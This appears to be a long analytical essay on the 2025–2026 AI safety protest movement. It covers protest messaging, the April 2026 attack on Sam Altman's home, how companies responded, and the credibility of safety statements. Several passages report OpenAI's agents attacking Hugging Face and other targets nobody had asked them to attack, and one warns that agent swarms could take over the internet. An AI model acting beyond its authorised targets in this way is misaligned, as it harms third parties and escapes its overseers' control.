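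The test ranks messages against each other, so a theme can come last and still persuade people. Someone who calls a message compelling also won't necessarily turn up to a march, as the petition experiment suggests. The paper's summary overstates the result by describing existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception matters because younger adults have turned against AI most sharply since then.

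The events of 2026 fit the paper's theory that people respond to vivid, recent examples better than they fit its advice. PauseAI's sign-ups peaked in September, after the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes urgent concern about losing control of AI entering the national conversation after the same events. Warnings about extinction clearly can attract recruits. But the hack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, was a vivid and recent example, and it may have made an abstract danger easier to imagine.

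A message that doesn't move most people can still strongly motivate a few. Matthew Khoriaty, whom Marketplace met at an AI safety picnic, had turned down an Amazon job paying nearly $200,000 for a fellowship paying a third as much, because he thought the world was at risk. Such a message may help a movement recruit organisers, but a movement that needs millions of voters probably has to talk about jobs and children as well.

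Crowd sizes do not show whether a wider message draws more people. The July 2026 march, which combined several grievances, may have drawn twice as many people as the one in March, which was mainly about extinction. The wider message could explain the difference, but so could four more months of publicity and layoffs. San Francisco's "Freeze AI Now" rally in October focused on everyday harms and was smaller than either march, though it was one of many rallies around the country that day.

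### Why a rise in concern after a march proves little

Public opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026, while the protests were growing. The timing alone doesn't show that the protests caused this, because people had many other reasons to turn against AI.

The strongest rival explanation is the backlash against data centres, which began before the first hunger strike and does not depend on any belief about superintelligence. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that residents of Peculiar, Missouri, organised against a proposed data centre in early 2024, and that the town's Board of Aldermen effectively ended the project that October by removing data centres from its permitted land uses. A household that blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill can turn against AI without ever hearing of a march. In the Annenberg panel, opposition to local data centres rose sharply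 during 2026, but the share expecting AI to harm the country did not rise. If marches about extinction had been driving opinion, that share should have risen too.

Job fears and AI incidents make it even harder to isolate the effect of protest, because they can both raise public concern and lead people to protest. Hunter Glenn, an organiser with Stop the AI Race, lost his job as a copywriter soon after his company began using AI tools, according to the Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs* (2026). He says he worries more about civilisation than about jobs. But if layoffs lead some people to protest and make many others uneasy, protest and concern will rise together even when neither affects the other.

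Organisers also time protests to coincide with industry events. Protesters gathered outside Anthropic on the day its shares began trading. The September march passed the Dreamforce technology conference, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the speakers, and Africanews notes that OpenAI had recently disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models. This timing is sensible publicity, but it means that differences between polls taken before and after a march will usually also reflect other AI news.

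Ordinary polls are also too small to detect a modest effect. If a march raised support for a pause from 50% to 51%, researchers would need about 39,000 people in each of two separate polls to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. Most polls in the news have between 1,000 and 2,000 respondents.

A better study would begin by randomly assigning several thousand people to read about an AI incident alone, or about the same incident followed by a lawful march, a blockade or a hunger strike. Any difference between the people who read about the march and those who read only about the incident would be due to the march. The researchers would measure awareness, support for a pause and liking for the protesters separately, and ask again a month later. They would also offer a real petition, since few people who say they will sign one do.

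Researchers would then need to test a real march, ideally one whose date does not depend on the news. Organisers could list ten possible weeks and draw lots. Pollsters would interview the same people before and after, both in the city with the march and in similar cities with their own layoffs and data-centre disputes. If support for a pause rose by five points in the first city and three points in the others, the best estimate of the march's effect would be two points. Pollsters could also ask whether data centres threaten the local water supply. A march about extinction should hardly change those answers, so a large shift would suggest that something else had affected opinion. Researchers would have to repeat the test over several marches, and organisers might well refuse, since they could no longer time a march to coincide with an event like a stock market debut.

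### Private persuasion or street protest?

Without such a study, people in the AI safety movement disagree about whether to protest. For years most of them tried to influence AI from inside, by working at laboratories, in government and at think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this approach with helping to bring about the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, parts of the European Union's AI Act and Britain's AI Security Institute, none of which required mass protests.

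The writer Anton Leicht fears that a mass movement would confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals and associate serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works for an AI evaluation company, expects that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the problem. He says the two sides already disagree about data centres' water use. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US favours a mass movement, but he has watched climate change become a partisan issue in the United States and wants to avoid the same outcome for AI "at all costs".

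Leicht's worry about association is, in effect, that radical protesters will reduce support for moderate groups (a negative radical flank effect). Simpson and colleagues found the opposite, but in conditions that made the groups easy to tell apart. His worry therefore remains reasonable while the public barely knows the groups, though it applies much less to lawful marches than to blockades. Experiments on sympathy for protesters cannot test his separate worry about bad proposals.

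Supporters of street protest reply that gains made in private were easy to undo. President Trump rescinded the Biden order, and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its own law. The industry has also entered electoral politics, launching a network of political funds in August 2025 with more than $100 million. De Simone draws on the oil industry's record on climate to argue that the movement should not trust companies or let them set the narrative. Private persuasion works best when officials are already willing to listen, and voters can give them a reason to. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted outside DeepMind, thinks a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company and that protesters have to come every day and be "actually annoying".

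Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, thinks a movement benefits from using several tactics at once. She cites Insulate Britain, whose road blockades were unpopular but, by her group's account, made home insulation a much more prominent issue and helped moderate groups win policy changes. She also says violence can bring down a whole movement. A mix of tactics works only if the groups share an aim, and AI's critics do not yet share one.

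Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with mass public support and overcame powerful economic interests. That campaign took about 50 years, and many people marching against AI do not think they have that long. Its organising committee formed in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades.

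## How did attacks on executives affect the view of peaceful protest?

After the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, peaceful AI protesters had to answer for the actions of a man most of them had probably never met. Press reports mentioned their marches alongside an attempted murder charge, and an OpenAI executive suggested that some criticism of AI was irresponsible. It is much less clear whether the wider public thinks worse of the protesters as a result.

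### The lockdown and the April attack

Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown. Transformer reported that an activist, said to be a senior member of Stop AI, had allegedly made a threat. Details were still emerging when the article came out, so it is weak evidence of what the activist said or did. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence.

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's home, starting a fire outside but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officers also found a document in which he apparently wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman.

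State prosecutors filed eight charges against the suspect, including two of attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty on 5 May. A judge then refused to release him before trial, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He also faces two federal charges, the more serious of which carries 5 to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

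Lawyers for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home say he was psychotic at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on 8 July that he was receiving treatment and that his preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, was due on 19 August. His lawyers were not asking at that point for mental-health diversion, which lets a defendant receive treatment instead of ordinary prosecution.

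Reports conflict about a second incident two days after the attack. The San Francisco Standard reported that Altman's home appeared to have been the target again, and police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that nothing indicated anyone was targeting his home. The blogger thezvi quotes both accounts in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* without choosing between them. OpenAI had good reason to take any threat to its chief executive seriously, so its denial casts doubt on whether this was a second attack.

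### How people reacted

PauseAI condemned the April attack and said Moreno-Gama had never been one of its activists. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) gives the group's account of its contact with him. He joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. In early December he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

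His involvement was slight, but more recent than some early coverage suggested. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026), citing the Associated Press, said he had posted on the forum two years before. But PauseAI confirmed to CNN that he had also posted in the weeks before the attack, according to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*.

He had also approached Stop AI. The group says he asked on its forum earlier in 2026 whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after someone told him it would. Stop AI also said it had removed its co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence" in 2025. Other accounts attribute the departure of one co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, to internal disputes, and Stop AI has a reason to stress how firmly it acted because it is under suspicion.

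Despite the condemnations, news coverage of the attack still mentioned the protest groups. The Decoder first described Moreno-Gama as probably a PauseAI follower, then added the group's denial. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), an Associated Press article, described his writing about human extinction. Fortune's headline for the article called him an "AI doomer", slang for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. SFist's report on the charges mentioned the March protest by Stop the AI Race. It called the protest peaceful but described the organisers as "a similar group" to PauseAI. Some readers may therefore have first heard of a lawful march in an article about an attempted killing.

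Some people online approved of the attack. Duffy found X users who called it "justified" and one who compared the attacker to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. The comments that most alarmed thezvi were on Instagram, from people who seemed to have no particular interest in extinction. These comments can't show how many people approved, because people with strong feelings are more likely to post and reporters are more likely to quote shocking posts.

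Doug McAdam, a Stanford University sociologist who studies social movements, told CNN that it was "not unusual" for movements like this to produce a radical flank. He thought the AI safety movement was gaining visibility and leverage even while people criticised its fringe. His view was closer to a forecast than a finding, because he was speaking within days of the attack and drawing on the history of other movements.

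The experiments on radical flanks give McAdam's argument only limited support because none of the radicals in them tried to kill anyone. Moderates are also harder to tell from radicals when a headline calls the suspect an "AI doomer" and many peaceful protesters expect catastrophe too.

### Do warnings of extinction incite violence?

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said after the attack that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that spreading such ideas has consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly disagreed. He condemned the violence but thought it was wrong to lump all critics together as "doomers" or suggest that they should not voice their concerns. He later said that Lehane's full remarks had changed his impression, because Lehane had also accepted that people have legitimate reasons to question AI.

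Altman's response was mixed. In a blog post quoted by SFist, he said he had underestimated "the power of words and narratives" and called for less heated rhetoric, but he also wrote that fear of AI was justified and that much criticism of the industry was sincere and valid. His remark about words apparently referred to a critical magazine profile that had little to do with protesters' warnings. He called the profile "incendiary" but later withdrew that description.

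The argument that warnings incite violence is that someone who believes a few executives are about to kill everyone he loves may come to see killing them as self-defence. Most people who believe AI could cause extinction reject that conclusion. thezvi, who thinks it likely that AI will kill everyone, says that violence would be immoral even if it worked and that nothing hurts the cause more. Violence also seems likely to fail, because killing one chief executive would leave his company and all its rivals in place.

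This argument also applies to the companies. Altman signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. If saying that AI could kill everyone is irresponsible in itself, then he and the other executives who signed were irresponsible too. Their words also reach far more people than PauseAI's.

A narrower version of the argument is that hostile language about particular people is to blame. thezvi asks AI's critics to stop calling laboratory staff "murderers" or "evil", and to stop saying that the companies brought the violence on themselves, even if the critics think these statements are accurate. Critics could still describe the danger. It would be fairer to ask this of both sides, since the AI critic Gary Marcus says an investor called for violence against him. Still, saying that a company is risking everyone's life is a serious accusation, and no choice of words can make it harmless.

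Rhetoric was a cause of the April attack only if Moreno-Gama encountered it before he decided to act and it made him more likely to do so. Someone already drawn to violence may seek out a forum that matches his fears, and his messages there would look much like those of someone the forum had radicalised. thezvi admits that nobody knows how much each process contributed in this case.

These warnings could increase violence even though almost everyone who hears them stays peaceful. If a warning reached 100 million people and raised each one's chance of attacking someone from one in 100 million to two in 100 million, the expected number of attackers would double from one to two. A single attack can't show whether the risk has changed by that much.

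Moreno-Gama's writings are good evidence of his stated reason. He published six long posts between January and March 2026. In one, "A Eulogy for Man", he compared the arrival of advanced AI to the conquest of weaker civilisations by stronger ones. He blamed "a few insecure men at the top" and wrote that they had already made the choice for everyone else. He then praised a figure he called the Warrior, who is willing to kill for his ideas. The document police found on him was partly about "our impending extinction".

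The published excerpts don't show where he got these beliefs or what turned them into a plan. He praised people who kill for an idea, which a warning about extinction doesn't do. He also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of an AI podcast, so at least part of his inspiration seems to have been a killing unrelated to AI. People who explain their own violence may also leave out motives that make them look less noble.

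His mental health makes the cause harder to identify. The defence says he began seeing a psychiatrist in February and has more than one diagnosis. His December message came before that, but people are often ill for months before they see a doctor. Illness might have turned an ordinary worry into an obsession, or the worry might have made an existing illness worse. Prosecutors say he planned the attack for weeks, which makes a sudden impulse unlikely but doesn't rule out psychosis. If they are right, the magazine profile, which appeared only that week, could at most have affected his timing or hardened his resolve.

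Other people have turned to violence over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman, Ron Gibson, and left a note reading "no data centers". Concern about threats against public figures of all kinds had also grown in the United States in the preceding few years. Softer language about extinction might reduce one source of danger but would do little about the others.

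PauseAI argues that peaceful protest makes violence less likely, because people with legitimate fears and no peaceful way to act on them may act alone, without anyone to support or restrain them. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, also fears that "much darker movements" could arise if peaceful ones lose influence. "A Eulogy for Man" provides some support for this view, since its turn to violence follows the claim that others have already decided humanity's future. Someone who thought he could still influence that decision would have had less reason to despair.

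But Moreno-Gama had been on PauseAI's server for about two years, and access to a peaceful group did not stop him. PauseAI could fairly reply that his 34 messages there were a poor substitute for friends and regular work on a campaign. The November 2025 lockdown is harder to reconcile with PauseAI's argument if the allegation was true, because a senior activist would have had both friends and regular work in the movement.

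It is also uncertain whether Moreno-Gama acted alone. In June 2026, police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The reported evidence was a phone call she had made to his hotel, which is far from enough to show that she knew about any plan.

Testing either theory would require evidence from many cases. Researchers could compare people who have threatened AI companies with people who hold the same beliefs but have never threatened anyone. If hostile language is a cause, the first group should have seen more of it before making their threats. If peaceful groups help, people who joined them should be less likely to go on to make threats than similar people who did not. Researchers would have to account for mental illness and earlier interest in violence, and with so few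 known cases, the results would probably be inconclusive for now.

### Did the public turn against the protesters?

To measure the damage to the movement, pollsters would have needed to ask people about AI protesters shortly before 10 April and again afterwards. It is not clear that anyone did. The Annenberg panel surveyed people before and after the attack, but its results are about AI and data centres.

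Those results show no sign that the violence made people more comfortable with AI development. Pessimism about AI held roughly steady and opposition to local data centres grew, despite the attack on Altman's home and the shooting in Indianapolis. But people can oppose a data centre and still think badly of those who protest outside OpenAI. A larger rise in opposition could also have hidden a small backlash.

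The attack does not seem to have frightened off the movement's own supporters, since the San Francisco march in July was at least as large as the one in March. But turnout is weak evidence of how everyone else reacted, because a few hundred committed people can keep marching even if millions of others want nothing to do with them.

An experiment could still measure part of the effect. Researchers could randomly split a large sample into two groups, tell one about the April attack, then show both the same report of a lawful march and compare their support for the marchers. A third group could be told about the attack and also read PauseAI's condemnation before seeing the report, which would show whether disowning an attacker restores any lost support.

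## How have the companies and their leaders answered the protesters?

The companies have rarely answered the protesters directly. Nobody reported any dialogue between Anthropic and Guido Reichstadter during the 30 days he fasted outside its headquarters in 2025. In 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories began calling for slower AI development themselves, but they have offered less than the marchers want them to promise.

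### Silence and security measures

Ignoring a hunger strike does a company little harm, whereas a reply from Dario Amodei would have given reporters another story. If the fast started arguments among Anthropic's staff, outsiders would probably not have heard them, so Amodei's silence doesn't show that nobody at the company was listening.

Security measures have been more visible. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an activist's alleged threat, and a judge ordered Reichstadter to stay away from the company's premises. The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 made such precautions easier to justify. People can still march lawfully under these measures, but the measures are not a response to their arguments.

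### How institutions usually respond

Most institutions do respond when people challenge their use of AI, usually by resisting. For *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Yulu Pi and five colleagues compared 43 such disputes. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "sue", drew on two earlier academic collections, and added prominent cases from the news. From 87 candidates they chose disputes in which identifiable people took action and made specific demands of an identifiable institution. They stopped when new cases no longer added anything to their categories, which cover six kinds of resistance:

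- **Denying responsibility.** Air Canada claimed that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.
- **Denying or playing down harm.** The robotaxi company Cruise at first left out of its report to regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.
- **Restricting challenges.** Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government prevents it from withdrawing its services, whatever its employees demand.
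- **Defending the system.** Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" and "dependable".
- **Avoiding scrutiny.** Idaho claimed that its formula for setting disabled people's care budgets was a trade secret.
- **Conceding a little, or late.** Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring its workers and continued the practice in the meantime.

Pi and her colleagues also sorted the outcomes into four levels: relief for individuals, changes to the AI system (including its withdrawal), wider changes to policy or services, and minimal or unresolved outcomes. They put Reichstadter's hunger strike and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the last level. These are the only two of the 43 cases in which they coded the response as "symbolic or no response", a code that doesn't distinguish a polite statement from silence.

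Their explanation is that the hunger strikers had no leverage and could not point to a tangible harm traceable to Anthropic. The pause letter also concerned harms that had not yet happened, and it threatened the commercial future of the whole industry. Google employees had an easier target in 2018, when more than 4,000 of them signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. In June of that year, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Google could give up one contract and keep the rest of its business, but a pause in frontier development would interrupt the main business of OpenAI or Anthropic.

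The study can't show how often protest works. Institutions abandoned the disputed system in 16 of the 43 cases, but the researchers drew partly on earlier work about why institutions drop algorithms, so successes are probably over-represented. They relied on public sources, which rarely reveal what a company changes internally. They also treated the pause letter as a dispute that ended in 2023, before industry leaders began to discuss slowing down.

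### Agreement in principle

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closest to agreeing with the protesters. In January 2026 he answered a question about a collective pause with "I think so." Michaël Trazzi had fasted outside DeepMind's London office the previous September to get a similar statement from him, but the timing doesn't show that the fast influenced his answer. Hassabis's reply also didn't specify what would count as a pause or who would check it.

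In an essay that July, Hassabis proposed an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The body could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

### The employees' letter

Later in July, more than a thousand employees of frontier laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public letter that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

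The letter's request is milder than the marchers' demand. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports the request but reads it as preparation for future coordination that doesn't change the pace now.

Some of the signatories' personal comments resemble protest slogans. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it. Trazzi wants chief executives to speak publicly for much the same reason.

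### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the July hack of Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

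Amodei's plan has three steps. First, Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that this last step has four levels of possible agreement with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and ending with the most ambitious, a full pause.

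The marchers' demand has six parts, and they fare quite differently:

| What the marchers ask for | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Amodei, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive of every major laboratory should speak | Employees speak, Amodei among them | Amodei speaks for Anthropic, and rivals endorse his general aim |
| A public commitment | A request to the US government | A commitment to admit outside evaluators, with proposals for the rest |
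| To pause | Tools to "deliberately pace" progress | Slower progress, which "does not mean halting model training" |
| Frontier model development | Automated AI development, in which AI does the research | Improvements in the capabilities of AI models |
| If every other major laboratory in the world does so | An international effort, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone | Limits among companies in democracies, then an attempt at agreement with China |
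| Credibly | A request for technical tools that do not yet exist | Evaluators inside each company |

AI company leaders have accepted much of the protesters' reasoning, but not the pause itself. They agree that competition prevents any one company from stopping, that slower progress would make AI safer, and that verification is needed.

Amodei doesn't think the protesters were right all along. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable argument about technical research, but a pause would also have given governments time to prepare. The July letter, which Amodei signed, says the world still lacks the governance tools to control the pace of AI, and people could have started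 building those tools without a powerful model to study.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely.

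These reasons are stronger against a one-sided pause than against the conditional one that Trazzi wants. Even if a worldwide pause is infeasible, a company that promises to join one loses nothing as long as its rivals keep racing. Authoritarian states could not get ahead during a pause that their own laboratories had credibly joined. Amodei's other two reasons still apply to a worldwide pause, which would delay cures for disease and would be wasteful if companies can already make AI safe. He could also reasonably worry that political pressure would force Anthropic to honour the promise on weak evidence that its rivals had stopped.

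Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. The marchers want a promise that depends on other companies' actions, which outsiders could at least try to observe, rather than on Anthropic's beliefs.

The November essay doesn't mention Reichstadter, but it comes close to answering his question about what gave Amodei the right to put other people's lives at risk. Amodei wrote that it was a mistake to think of AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because careful developers could make the risk very small. But Reichstadter was asking about consent, and even a small risk can be one nobody agreed to take. Amodei did write in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, which is different from having a say in whether Anthropic builds it.

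thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that good practice can make the risks small and doesn't try to argue for it. He also questions Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry so that rivals will copy its safety practices, since a leading company encourages them to race as well.

Some of Amodei's November proposals would partly satisfy the protesters who had gathered outside Anthropic 11 days earlier to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. He proposed a legal speed limit, which could mean a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Elliot Callender continued his hunger strike outside the company's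 offices after the announcement.

### How the other leaders replied

The heads of the four largest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, though they did not all endorse the same thing.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Axios reported that he had already spoken in July about the "need" to slow down. Amodei had also asked for exemptions from antitrust law, which can prevent competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. In a second post, quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman said the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on safety.

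Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to the standards body he had proposed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors and wanted mechanisms "to make this more than just talk", but also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster.

Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then qualified it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. Withholding them would resemble the halt to releases that Trazzi wanted in 2025, but it would not meet his 2026 demand, which also covers development.

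These replies partly test Trazzi's theory that global coordination would follow once enough leaders spoke publicly. By early December the leaders had spoken and Anthropic had delayed its own training run, but there was no joint pause. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published a separate proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Trazzi could fairly object that the leaders never made the promise he had in mind.

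Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of the September essay. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's other positions gave the newspaper some grounds for suspicion and would make it hard to persuade China to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and said a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

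### Objections to the companies' answer

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unrestrained race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. Amodei partly answers the objection to self-policing in his second essay, where he writes that only legislation could ensure widespread compliance, but he also supplied the outline for that legislation.

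The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* similarly complains that small companies could not afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants. The marchers' own demand would also favor the leading companies, because if every laboratory stopped developing frontier models, today's leaders would keep their lead for as long as the pause lasted.

Other critics think the companies have conceded too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to the November essay by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban is much closer to what Stop AI wants than to anything the companies have offered.

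### Did the protests cause the change?

Trazzi's group marched in San Francisco in July, the employees published their letter later that month, and Amodei's essay followed in September. The laboratories were under pressure from several directions that summer, so the timing alone does not show that the marches worked.

The Hugging Face hack also happened in July. Fortune (2026) reported that government restrictions had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Two Anthropic employees, Jacob Coxon and Jon Benton, resigned with public warnings in the weeks before Amodei's essay. Any of these events could have influenced a chief executive even if there had been no marches.

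Amodei gave two reasons, and protest was not one of them. This is only weak evidence that the protests had no effect, because a chief executive who credited protesters would encourage them to return. The protests might also have worked indirectly, by influencing employees who later signed the letter. Researchers could ask the signatories when and why they changed their minds, and compare those who worked near the protests with those in other cities.

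McDonnell and King (2013) found that boycotted firms made more prosocial claims, meaning public statements of their commitment to socially valued aims. If AI companies behave the same way, protests should lead to more safety statements, whether or not the companies slow down. Their leaders did make more of these statements in 2026, but the hack and the resignations would have had the same effect. The comparison with boycotts is also loose, because a march doesn't reduce a company's sales unless its customers join in.

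A fairer test would count each company's safety statements in the weeks after a march, leaving out marches that coincided with major AI news. If the company made more statements in those weeks, protest would be a likely cause. Researchers would still have to check separately whether the company trained or released its models more slowly.

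## Why are some safety statements believed and others not?

When the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, listeners have to judge whether he means it and whether he is right. The two answers may differ, because a speaker can be sincere but badly mistaken, or manipulative but happen to be telling the truth.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whether or not one can monitor or control them. They argue that people decide whom to trust by judging three qualities:

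- Ability is competence in the matter at hand.
- Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is keeping to principles which that person finds acceptable.

People seem to distrust AI companies mostly because they doubt the companies' benevolence and integrity. In Anthropic's survey, Americans trusted independent experts far more than AI companies to make decisions about AI, even though the companies employ many of the leading experts. If people mainly doubted the companies' ability, the gap should be much smaller.

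A warning of catastrophe can make people doubt both a company's integrity and its benevolence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* gives the obvious reply to an executive who predicts vastly more powerful AI: "Then why are you racing to build it?" When the warnings come from companies that are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development, critics suspect either hypocrisy, which would be a failure of integrity, or marketing that frightens people to sell a product, which would be a failure of benevolence. The companies can fairly reply that they work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them and may be warning about progress the public can't see yet, but the public then has to take their word for it.

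Researchers and the public also interpret probabilities differently. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand in a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Most people would take the same figure as a warning, since nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. A researcher trying to be candid about uncertainty may therefore seem to admit recklessness.

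### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so insincere speakers can make it as easily as sincere ones. A costly signal is an act that requires a sacrifice, which sincere speakers are more willing to make. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the classic example. Employers can infer from a degree that an applicant is capable, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as capable people find it easier to finish.

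A warning is weak evidence of sincerity if many insincere leaders would give one too. Suppose a hypothetical listener thinks there is a 40% chance that an AI company leader is sincere about the dangers. She expects 90% of sincere leaders to issue a public warning, but also 60% of insincere ones, because warnings attract attention. Out of 1,000 leaders, she would expect warnings from 360 of the 400 sincere ones and 360 of the 600 insincere ones. Only half of the leaders who warn would be sincere, so hearing a warning should raise her belief from 40% to just 50%.

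Now suppose that 30% of sincere leaders would take some costly step, such as giving up a large shareholding, but only 2% of insincere ones would. That makes 120 sincere leaders and 12 insincere ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(sincere | act) = (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6) = 0.12 / 0.132 ≈ 0.91

The size of a leader's sacrifice matters less than how much more often sincere leaders would make it than insincere ones. In this example, sincere leaders are 15 times as likely as insincere leaders to make the sacrifice, but only 1.5 times as likely to issue a warning. A leader who doesn't make the sacrifice reveals little, since most sincere leaders don't make it either, so the listener's belief that the leader is sincere would fall only from 0.4 to about 0.32. If the sacrifice also brought fame, and 10% of insincere leaders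 would make it for that reason, seeing a leader make it would raise the listener's belief only to about 0.67.

Speakers are also more persuasive when they seem to argue against their own interest. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) tested this in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*. Students read a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. Some had read that he had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters, so they expected him to defend the company. Others had read that he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. Students found the speech less biased and more persuasive when it contradicted their expectations.

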